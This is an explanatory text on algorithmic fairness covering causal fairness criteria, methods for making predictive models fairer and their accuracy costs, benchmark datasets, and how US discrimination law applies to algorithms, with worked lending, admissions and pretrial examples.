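Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example. In the autumn of 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In 1975, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell found that the gap largely disappeared when they looked at departments separately. The table shows the six largest departments.

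| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

More than half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Over 90% of the women applied to the four departments that rejected most applicants.

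Two universities could produce this same table in different ways. At the first, applicants chose the subjects they liked. At the second, staff in departments A and B told women not to bother applying. Most people would judge the second university more harshly, but any criterion calculated from sex, department and decision must have the same result for both. The table also omits qualifications. If the women who applied to department D were better qualified than the men, nearly equal admission rates there would hide discrimination.

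### Counterfactual fairness

Telling such cases apart requires assumptions about what causes what. A causal model lists the variables, draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, and gives an equation for each variable. It also includes background factors, *U*, that nothing in the model causes.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used such models to define fairness for an individual. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Formally, for a person with inputs *x* in group *a*, and any other group *a*′,

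P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*),

where *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the prediction that the same person would have received in group *a*′.

The calculation has three steps. Suppose that, because of unequal schooling, one group averages 150 on an entrance test and another averages 160, and that a person's score is the group average plus a background factor. For an applicant in the first group who scored 158, the analyst infers a background factor of 8, changes her group in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on it, which gives a score of 168. A model that uses the raw score would treat the two versions of her differently, while a model that uses only the background factor would treat them the same. In general, any prediction based solely on things that group membership does not affect is counterfactually fair.

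Deleting the protected attribute can make predictions less fair. In an example from the paper, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at colour will overcharge people of that race. If it also knows the driver's race, it can separate the two reasons for owning a red car and charge only for aggression.

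Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades, entrance scores, race and sex. The typical error was 0.873 with all the inputs and 0.894 without race and sex. Two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% above the lowest. The loss of accuracy looks small, but the researchers checked fairness by assuming that their own causal model was true. They acknowledge that data can't fully confirm such a model, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

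The definition also offers a way around the impossibility theorems. If group membership affects the outcome, Kusner and colleagues would have the lender predict only the part of the outcome that it does not affect. That part has the same base rate in every group, so the fairness criteria no longer conflict. But a lender still loses money when someone defaults, even if the borrower lost his job because of prejudice. And subtracting the group average from each score comes close to the US Employment Service's old policy of ranking test-takers within their ethnic group. Some critics have concluded that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, a view that *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects. A lender can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. If it selects carefully in one group and by lottery in the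 other, it can approve both at the same rate, but a good borrower in the second group would have had a better chance in the first.

### Following the paths

Counterfactual fairness blocks every influence of group membership, though often only some of those influences seem wrong. At Berkeley, sex could affect admission directly, through the admissions committees' decisions, or indirectly, through the department a person applied to. Path-specific fairness blocks only the paths that someone judges unfair.

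The Berkeley table is enough to estimate both the indirect and direct effects if the men and women who applied to the same department were equally qualified. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives the general formulas. The indirect effect comes from the difference in where men and women applied. If the men had applied to departments in the same proportions as the women, and each department had kept its admission rate for men, the men's overall rate would have fallen from 45% to 30%. The direct effect comes from the difference in admission rates within departments. If the women had been admitted at the men's rates in the departments they applied to, the six departments would have admitted 555 women instead of 557. This estimate depends somewhat on whose choices the analyst holds fixed. If the men had been admitted at the women's rates in the departments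 they applied to, their overall rate would have been 52% instead of 45%. Neither calculation suggests that the committees as a whole favoured men.

So almost the whole gap arises through the choice of department. Bickel and his colleagues thought upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields, which would be unfair but not the admissions committees' doing. A causal model can show how much each path contributes to the gap, but people have to decide which paths are acceptable.

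Drawing a full causal model of a real institution is hard, but two approaches require less. One calculates a range of possible effects when the data can't determine a single figure. *FairPFN* (2025) explains that the other, by Plečko and Bareinboim, sorts variables into a few broad roles, so the analyst doesn't need to know every causal link between them.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

All of these calculations treat sex as one variable and the choice of department as another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what sex is. In their view, a category such as sex or race is made up of social relations and meanings, not a shared physical trait. If a society regards some subjects as suitable for women, that expectation is part of what it means to be a woman there, rather than an effect of being one. It would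 then be confused to ask what would happen if only a person's sex changed, because much of what would be held fixed is part of sex. An arrow from sex to department may also make a dispute about what counts as discrimination look like a technical question.

Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible on its own. Experiments can make some of these changes, as when researchers change the names on job applications to alter the race that employers perceive. This reply works well for direct discrimination by a decision maker, but less well for claims about what someone's schooling or income would have been, because no experiment changes a person's whole upbringing.

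*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries a different kind of counterfactual, called backtracking. The analyst asks what earlier circumstances would have had to be different, instead of changing a person's race while keeping the past fixed. This avoids assuming that race can be separated from everything else, and on the law-school data it can lead to different conclusions about the models. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes shifting attention from hypothetical changes of race or sex to the circumstances in which people live.

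### What causal criteria cost

Even a correct causal model may lead to bad decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants, in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities and so lower average test scores. They then found the best admissions policy under each of several causal criteria. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class, so anyone who values both would prefer it, however they weigh the two. They proved that this happens for almost every possible population under most of these criteria, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness.

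For the college in the simulation, those two criteria allowed only a lottery with the same chance for everybody. To be fair, the chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group. None of them has a higher chance than she does, so the average can equal hers only if they all have the same chance as her. If she might have had any test score in the other group, everyone there has the same chance, and applying the condition again extends this to everyone in her own group.

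The argument fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, like the fixed ten points in the entrance-test example. The college could then use two thresholds ten points apart. One of the two law-school models was built on this kind of assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such exact shifts unlikely in practice, because race affects people's scores in complicated and varied ways. Some versions of path-specific fairness avoid the lottery by comparing averages over broader sets of people, but they usually still lead to policies when another policy would do better on both counts.

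This finding is a strong reason not to impose a causal criterion on a decision without checking its consequences. It is a weaker argument against causal reasoning, because Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, which involves no causal model. Their theorem also applies only to people who judge a policy by who gets in and who graduates. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to penalise an applicant for a disadvantage caused by race might accept fewer graduates to avoid doing so, but would probably not accept admission by lottery.

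*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models mainly as a way to make explicit the assumptions behind any definition of fairness. An investigator can use a causal model for that purpose without constraining anyone's decisions. At Berkeley, she would use it to investigate why so few women applied to departments A and B, rather than to investigate the admissions committees.

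## How is a model made fairer, and what does it cost in accuracy?

A lender that has chosen a fairness criterion can work towards it by changing the training data (pre-processing), how the algorithm learns from that data (in-processing), or the decisions the lender makes with the finished score (post-processing).

### Changing the data

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), Kamiran and Calders described several ways to prepare a training set. One, which they call massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes. Another, reweighing, leaves every record as it is and changes only how much each one counts. The weight compares how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated with how common it actually is:

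weight(*a*, *y*) = P(*A* = *a*) × P(*Y* = *y*) / P(*A* = *a*, *Y* = *y*).

Suppose the lender's training set has 1,000 people from group A, of whom 500 repaid, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 repaid.

| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 500 | 17.5% | 25% | 0.70 | 350 |
| Group A, defaulted | 500 | 32.5% | 25% | 1.30 | 650 |
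| Group B, repaid | 200 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, defaulted | 800 | 32.5% | 40% | 0.81 | 650 |

In the weighted data, 35% of each group repays. An algorithm that minimises weighted error gives a mistake about a repayer in group B two and a half times the weight of one about a repayer in group A. This pushes the model towards independence but doesn't guarantee it, because other inputs still correlate with group membership, and two groups with the same average score can have very different shares of people above a threshold of 0.75.

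In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed replacing a model's inputs with learned representations that no longer reveal the protected attribute. The owner of the data could then give the new version to another firm to train on, without relying on that firm to use a fairness method. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler, related method by Feldman and colleagues, which converts each value into a percentile within the person's own group. The US Employment Service did much the same to test scores in the 1980s. When base rates differ between groups, Zemel's and Feldman's methods also remove some information about who will repay a loan.

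### Changing the training

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed how to get a fairer model by running an ordinary learning algorithm repeatedly with different weights. For equal selection rates, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. Train a model in the usual way and measure the gap in approval rates.
2. Add a surcharge to the cost of approving anyone from the group with the higher rate, and give the other group a discount.
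3. Turn the new costs into a label and a weight for each training example, and train again.
4. Raise the surcharge while the gap persists, and lower it if the gap reverses.
5. Stop when neither a new model nor a new surcharge would change the result by more than a small tolerance.

Suppose refusing a good borrower costs the lender one unit and approving a defaulter costs three. The two groups are the same size, and the surcharge and discount have reached 0.2.

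| Training example | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group A, defaulted | 0 | 3.2 | Refuse | 3.2 |
| Group B, repaid | 1 | −0.2 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0 | 2.8 | Refuse | 2.8 |

Each example is labelled with the decision that has the lower cost and weighted by the difference between the two costs. For an applicant whose chance of repaying is *r*, refusal has an expected cost of *r* and approval has an expected cost of 3(1 − *r*) plus the surcharge. Approval has the lower expected cost when *r* is above (3 + surcharge)/4, which is 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B. A model with group as an input therefore uses two thresholds, one on either side of the original 0.75. A model without it has to approximate those thresholds through proxies for group.

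Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm uses weights similar to those of reweighing, but keeps adjusting them until the measured gap is small enough. The final decision rule picks at random among the models trained along the way, and they proved that its error is close to the lowest possible under the fairness constraint. A lender that doesn't want a random rule can try a range of penalties and keep the single best model, which is practical when there are only two groups. The method also works for equal error rates. It can't handle calibration or equal positive predictive values, because those compare people who received the same score or decision, and that set of people changes with each new model.

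The lender needs to know people's groups to train the model, but not to decide on a new applicant. This helps because applicants may not state their race, and the law may restrict its use.

### Changing the decisions

Hardt and colleagues changed the thresholds without changing the model. Their method draws an ROC curve for each group, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups, so the lender picks a point at the same height on each curve, which sets that group's threshold. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, so both groups must be at the same point, and the curves may not cross at a useful point.

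Suppose two new groups, C and D, each have 800 repayers and 200 defaulters, and the lender's score is more informative about group C. At the most profitable threshold, 0.75, the lender approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group C, but 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group D. No threshold gives group D the same rates as group C, so the lender can equalise the rates only by making worse decisions about group C.

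| Rule for group C | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 60% | 0% |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 90% | 10% |
| Low threshold | 100% | 60% |
| Coin toss between the high and low thresholds | 80% | 30% |

Under the last rule, the lender approves everyone in group C above the high threshold, refuses everyone below the low threshold, and tosses a coin for those in between. Both groups now have the same error rates. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs three, the lender's profit on group C falls from 660 units (720 − 60) to 460 (640 − 180), and its profit on group D stays at 460.

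Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible prediction, changing only the thresholds produces a decision rule as good as any other that satisfies the same criterion. If the score is nearly the best possible, the rule is nearly optimal too. The main practical drawback is that the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision.

The coin toss also gives everyone it covers the same chance, despite the differences between them. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, a 2023 paper, replaces it with a chance of approval that rises with the score. In the paper's version of the credit case described next, a white applicant with a rescaled score of 49.5 is 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25. The groups still have equal error rates, and accuracy is comparable.

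### What each criterion costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, 82% of people did not default. They therefore assumed that a lender breaks even at that score, so a default costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times what it earns from a borrower who repays. They calculated the most profitable thresholds for Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers under five policies.

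| Policy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Each group's threshold is where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

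Under the first two policies, black borrowers who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reversed that pattern. Equal opportunity removed the gap and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalised odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Equalised odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

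The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. Default on any account is far more common than default on a particular new loan, which happened in about 2% of cases at the same cut-off. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure partly because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that these constraints are often designed for the wrong goal. They consider a judge who can detain defendants before trial to prevent violent crime. Let *p* be a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and *c* the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented. Detaining that defendant has an expected net benefit of *p* − *c*, so the total benefit is highest when the judge detains everyone whose *p* is above *c* and nobody else, whatever their race.

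Any rule other than a single risk threshold for all defendants either detains someone whose risk doesn't justify it or releases someone whose risk does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best way to satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates is usually to set a different threshold for each group. Two defendants with the same risk can then get different decisions because of their race.

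*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives the example of diabetes screening, where the patient bears most of the burden and gets most of the benefit. In a survey of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, they will screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of both groups, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some white patients would be tested unnecessarily.

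Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a decision maker applies the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat people at the margin, close to the threshold. Error rates are averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Groups with different base rates necessarily have different spreads of risk, so a single threshold will almost always produce unequal error rates. The paper warns that policymakers may overlook this, and cites a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

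How well a single threshold works depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates, and accurate estimates may require the protected attribute. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so one cut-off for both sexes was stricter for women. If a diabetes model ignored race, a threshold of 1.5% would in effect be 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Using the protected attribute to estimate risk differs from the race-blind policy in the credit case, which applied one cut-off to the lender's existing score.

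The argument also assumes that an error is equally harmful to everyone and that a decision about one person doesn't affect others. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* acknowledges that these assumptions can fail. For example, different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and a diverse class may benefit all its students. In such cases, the paper favors choosing group thresholds to achieve those results, which it doesn't expect a rule of equal error rates to produce.

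### Levelling down

Equalised odds can also level down, which means achieving equality only by making one side worse off. With groups C and D, the lender satisfied equalised odds by refusing 80 more good borrowers in group C and approving 40 more people there who would default. Nobody in group D was better off.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalised odds forces a lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. This is less of a problem with equal opportunity. With the same curves, the lender would do best with a true positive rate between 80% and 90% for both groups, so some good borrowers in group D would gain.

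A developer can also equalize false positive rates by making predictions worse for the disadvantaged group. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example using estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County and a detention threshold of 25%. The false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. The researchers grouped low-risk black defendants with high-risk ones and gave everyone in each group the group's average score. They did this for more and more defendants, but the two races' false positive rates became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random. By then, which black defendants were detained depended largely on chance rather than on their risk.

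A harmful policy can even lower the false positive rate. Suppose prosecutors begin to charge many black people with minor drug offences, and judges release them before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The total number of harmless black defendants rises while the number of them in jail stays the same, so the rate falls.

These cases are strong evidence against treating equal error rates as a goal in themselves. But some corrections narrow the gap without making another group worse off. For example, a lender can approve more good borrowers in the group it has been refusing.

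### Mismeasured risk and the burden of errors

One reply is that nobody knows the true risk. Suppose the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in another. A 25% chance of rearrest then means a 31% chance of reoffending in the first group and 50% in the second, so a judge who detains everyone with at least a 25% chance of rearrest is much stricter with the first group. The hospital tool had the same fault because it predicted cost instead of illness.

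*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* concedes this point and says there is no easy solution. The 2018 version suggests predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less affected by policing than arrests for minor offences. It also argues that fairness constraints don't solve the problem, because error rates calculated from the same arrest records are wrong too, and equalising them might reduce the injustice or increase it. The reply therefore weakens the case for a single threshold without showing that equal error rates would be better.

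Hardt and colleagues offer another reply, an argument about incentives that holds even if the records are accurate. Under a single threshold, the group that is harder to predict bears more of the errors. Their criteria move this burden to the lender, which can pay for better data. In the example, data that brought group D's rates up to group C's would earn an unconstrained lender another 200 units. A lender bound by equalised odds would earn another 400, because it could also stop making worse decisions about group C.

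The incentive works in this example because the two groups have the same base rate and differ only in how well the score predicts. If base rates differ, better data may not close the gap. In Broward County, a randomly chosen violent reoffender had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white ones. The estimates were about equally informative for both groups, but their false positive rates were far apart. So before imposing a constraint, it matters whether a gap comes from poor information about one group or from a real difference in risk.

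### How large is the trade-off?

Small corrections often cause only small losses. The lender that earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses three on a default expects to make 4*r* − 3 units on an applicant whose chance of repaying is *r*. If it lowers a group's threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, it expects to lose at most 0.2 units on each extra borrower. If it lowers the threshold to 0.65 instead, and applicants' chances of repaying are evenly spread, it approves twice as many extra people at twice the average loss, so the total loss is four times as high. Demographic parity was expensive in the credit case because the groups' scores were far apart, so the thresholds had to change a lot.

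In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Kit Rodolfa and colleagues studied applied projects in which agencies allocate limited resources in several policy areas. They found that making the allocation fairer caused a negligible loss of accuracy. By contrast, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that satisfying fairness criteria in Broward County could substantially reduce public safety. The results are compatible because the trade-off depends on the criterion, the size of the gap and the number of people near the cut-off.

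Researchers have also disagreed about which method loses the least accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with reweighing, relabelling and post-processing on four datasets. Almost every method greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though reweighing often left a substantial one. Post-processing removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors than their method. Hundreds of papers later proposed improvements on post-processing.

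In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found two common mistakes in comparisons of methods for making models fairer. Researchers made post-processing satisfy a fairness criterion exactly, which lowers accuracy more, while other methods usually satisfied it only approximately. The methods also started from different underlying models, so a method could score better simply because its model predicted better.

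Cruz and Hardt addressed the first mistake with a version of post-processing that allows a chosen level of disparity. They addressed the second by taking each fairness-constrained model and resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. They call this step unprocessing, and it shows how accurate the underlying score is without the constraint. They then picked the most accurate model overall and post-processed it to every level of disparity.

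They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. In every case, the single post-processed model was at least as accurate as all the others at the same level of disparity, within the margin of error. Learned representations reached low disparities but lost a lot of accuracy. The method of Agarwal and colleagues was among the better alternatives, though it took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate underlying score came from a fairness method, so these methods can still help find a good score.

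Hardt helped invent the method that performed best, but the experiment is large, its code is public, and its result agrees with the earlier theorem. The experiment used only data in tables, not images or text. It also doesn't show which method is best for a lender that can't use an applicant's group in its decisions.

All these studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which can make a correction seem to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. For example, a model that identified every good worker would seem less accurate than one that copied the prejudiced managers, if both were judged against the managers' reviews. A lender may also find several equally accurate models with different disparities, and can then choose a fairer one without losing accuracy.

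### Old datasets and their replacements

Many experiments that compare fairness methods use three old datasets. The most popular, Adult, comes from American census data that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared and donated to a public archive in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Kohavi and Becker intended it as a benchmark for learning algorithms, and no lender or employer bases decisions on this prediction. Researchers who use only this task can't tell whether their results depend on the $50,000 threshold or on the economy of the 1990s.

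German Credit is much smaller, with 1,000 people and data from 1973 to 1975. Researchers have used it to study sex discrimination, although its coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex reliably. Its size alone makes comparisons unreliable. If a researcher holds back 250 people for testing and 50 of them are good borrowers from the smaller group, an estimated true positive rate of 80% can easily be off by six percentage points by chance, which is larger than many of the differences between competing methods. Cruz and Hardt avoided this dataset for these reasons, and avoided COMPAS because of its measurement bias and the errors in how ProPublica assembled it. Agarwal and colleagues' tests included both Adult and COMPAS, so their results are weaker evidence than the later comparison.

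Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues offered a replacement in *Retiring Adult* (2021). They built a set of prediction tasks from much larger and more recent US census surveys, and released software called folktables that lets researchers define new tasks. Cruz and Hardt used five of the paper's tasks, with 2018 data.

| Task: predict whether a person | Records |
|---|---|
| Is employed | 2.3 million |
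| Has an income above $50,000 | 1.6 million |
| Has a long commute | 1.4 million |
| Has public health insurance | 1.1 million |
| Has recently moved | 0.6 million |

The data cover every state and several years, so a researcher can train a model in one place or year and test it in another. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold to allow comparison with Adult, but other versions use different thresholds. Recent work on new training methods also uses these data. For example, *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) uses the income task for California, where 62% of the sample is white, 17% Asian and 5% black.

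The new datasets solve the problems of size and age, and they make it easier to check whether a finding holds more widely. But they still contain survey answers, not decisions. A census record shows what someone earns, but not whether a bank refused them a loan or whether they would have repaid it.

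## What does discrimination law ask of an algorithm?

An American employer that sets a separate cut-off score for each racial group almost certainly breaks the law under the doctrine of disparate treatment, and one that uses a single cut-off for everybody may still break it under the doctrine of disparate impact. Courts developed both doctrines mainly in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and courts and regulators later applied versions of them to housing and credit.

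### Disparate treatment

Under Title VII, an employer may not treat anyone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This applies even if the employer is not hostile to the group and the generalisation behind the treatment is true. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the water and power department of Los Angeles, which made women pay about 15% more than men into their pensions because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but held that the law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. An employer that uses sex as an input to a hiring model because it improves the predictions is in much the same position.

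The doctrine also covers masking, if the applicant can prove that the employer intended to discriminate, but not the accidental discrimination that Barocas and Selbst thought more common. If a model gives black applicants lower scores because they live further from the office, and nobody chose distance as an input for its link to race, there is no disparate treatment.

### Disparate impact

Accidental discrimination falls under disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate,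 but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, after a Supreme Court decision had weakened it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
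2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. When the practice is a model, the alternative is a less discriminatory algorithm.

For the first step, federal agencies use a rule of thumb from guidelines they issued jointly in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group rate, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. The North Carolina diploma figures give a ratio of 0.35, well below the 0.8 threshold.

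The ratio doesn't account for sample size, so the guidelines allow exceptions, and courts often ask whether chance could explain the gap. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but that gap could easily arise by chance. If a model passes 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is seven times its standard error. A company that screens thousands of applicants can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule and still lose at the first step of a case. A practice that fails the rule can still be lawful if the employer can justify it.

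### Why prediction makes a good defence

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst argued that most discriminatory models would pass the second step, the test of business necessity. Courts disagree about how strict that test is, but they generally accept a selection method that predicts something relevant to the job. Learning algorithms are designed to find such predictive relationships. An employer that picks a sensible target and shows that its model predicts that target on new data has therefore already made most of its defence.

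This defence works for nearly every cause of discrimination that Barocas and Selbst identified. A model trained on prejudiced managers' reviews will appear accurate when the employer tests it against more of those reviews, and a model that uses commuting distance may well predict correctly who will quit. A court will ask whether the outcome the model predicts is relevant to the job, but it has little reason to ask whether predicting another relevant outcome would have excluded fewer people.

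Applicants have another chance at the third step, though a slim one. A better source of information, such as a skills test, usually costs more, and courts consider cost when they decide whether an alternative is equally effective. Applicants also have to identify the alternative themselves, usually without having seen the model or its data.

Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII covers little of the discrimination that data mining causes. They had to reason from cases about written tests and similar requirements, since courts had hardly dealt with hiring models. They also doubted that a small amendment would help. When a model is accurate because groups' circumstances are unequal, somebody has to decide how much of the burden of that inequality employers should bear, and Americans have never agreed on this.

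### Two replies

Pauline Kim, a law professor, agreed in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a correlation is too easy a defence for a system built to find correlations. But she blamed the way courts had adapted the doctrine to written tests, and thought Title VII itself could do more. The statute separately forbids employers to "classify" applicants in ways that tend to deprive people of opportunities because of race or sex, which Kim read as a ban on what she called classification bias. Under her reading, an employer would have to show that its model predicts well and that its data and design are free of bias against the group. The model trained on prejudiced reviews would fail that test. Commuting distance might pass, because it predicts accurately and has an obvious explanation. Her reading would therefore fix errors in models more readily than it would address unequal circumstances.

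Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein replied differently in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), comparing the model with the manager it replaces. A rejected applicant can rarely prove why a manager turned her down, and the manager may not know either. With a model, an investigator can examine the choice of target, inputs and training examples, change one of them, retrain the model and measure how the disparity changes. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same with the hospital tool when they replaced cost with illness as its target.

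The four said this depends on rules that force companies to keep records and open them to investigators. They were also writing mainly about proof. Even with much clearer evidence, an employer will still have the defence that worried Barocas and Selbst if an investigator finds that the target is legitimate, the data are sound and the gap comes from unequal circumstances.

### When the correction is itself discrimination

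An employer that finds a racial disparity may want to correct it, but the obvious corrections use race. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and candidates who had done well sued. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could have justified it only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the exams were job related and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

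The legal risk of correcting a model depends on how the correction uses race. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which gives each group its own threshold, carries the most risk. In 1991, Congress banned ranking test-takers within their ethnic group and using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. The legality of the training method of Agarwal and colleagues, which uses race only while the model learns, is less clear. An employer that responds to a gap by choosing a better target or collecting better data has the strongest case. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

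Kim relied on this passage in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017). New Haven's candidates had studied for and taken an exam before the city threw out the results. An employer that audits a model and replaces it for future applicants doesn't take away anyone's results, so she thought *Ricci* allowed this.

The Office of Legal Counsel now takes a much stricter view, arguing that even a race-neutral act is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Read literally, this would cover an employer that chose the fairer of two equally accurate models because it was fairer. The Office relies partly on a dissent Justice Alito wrote when the Supreme Court declined to hear a case in 2024. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) fear that the Court is moving the same way. They point out that a model can produce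 a racial disparity through proxies without anyone considering race, but anyone trying to reduce that disparity has to consider it. A strictly colour-blind rule would therefore restrict attempts to correct the disparity without addressing the disparity itself.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review their pending ones. He also told the Attorney General to look for ways to override state laws. A president can't repeal a statute, so the order's effect varies from one area of law to another.

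| Area | Federal change | What remains of disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | Agencies dropped the theory; Office of Legal Counsel opinion of 9 June 2026 | The 1991 statute and private lawsuits |
| Programmes with federal funding (Title VI) | The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rule in December 2025 | Very little, since the Supreme Court ended private suits in 2001 |
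| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | A new rule removed disparate impact from 21 July 2026; Office of Legal Counsel opinion of 12 June 2026 | Nothing in the federal rule, unless a court overturns the change |
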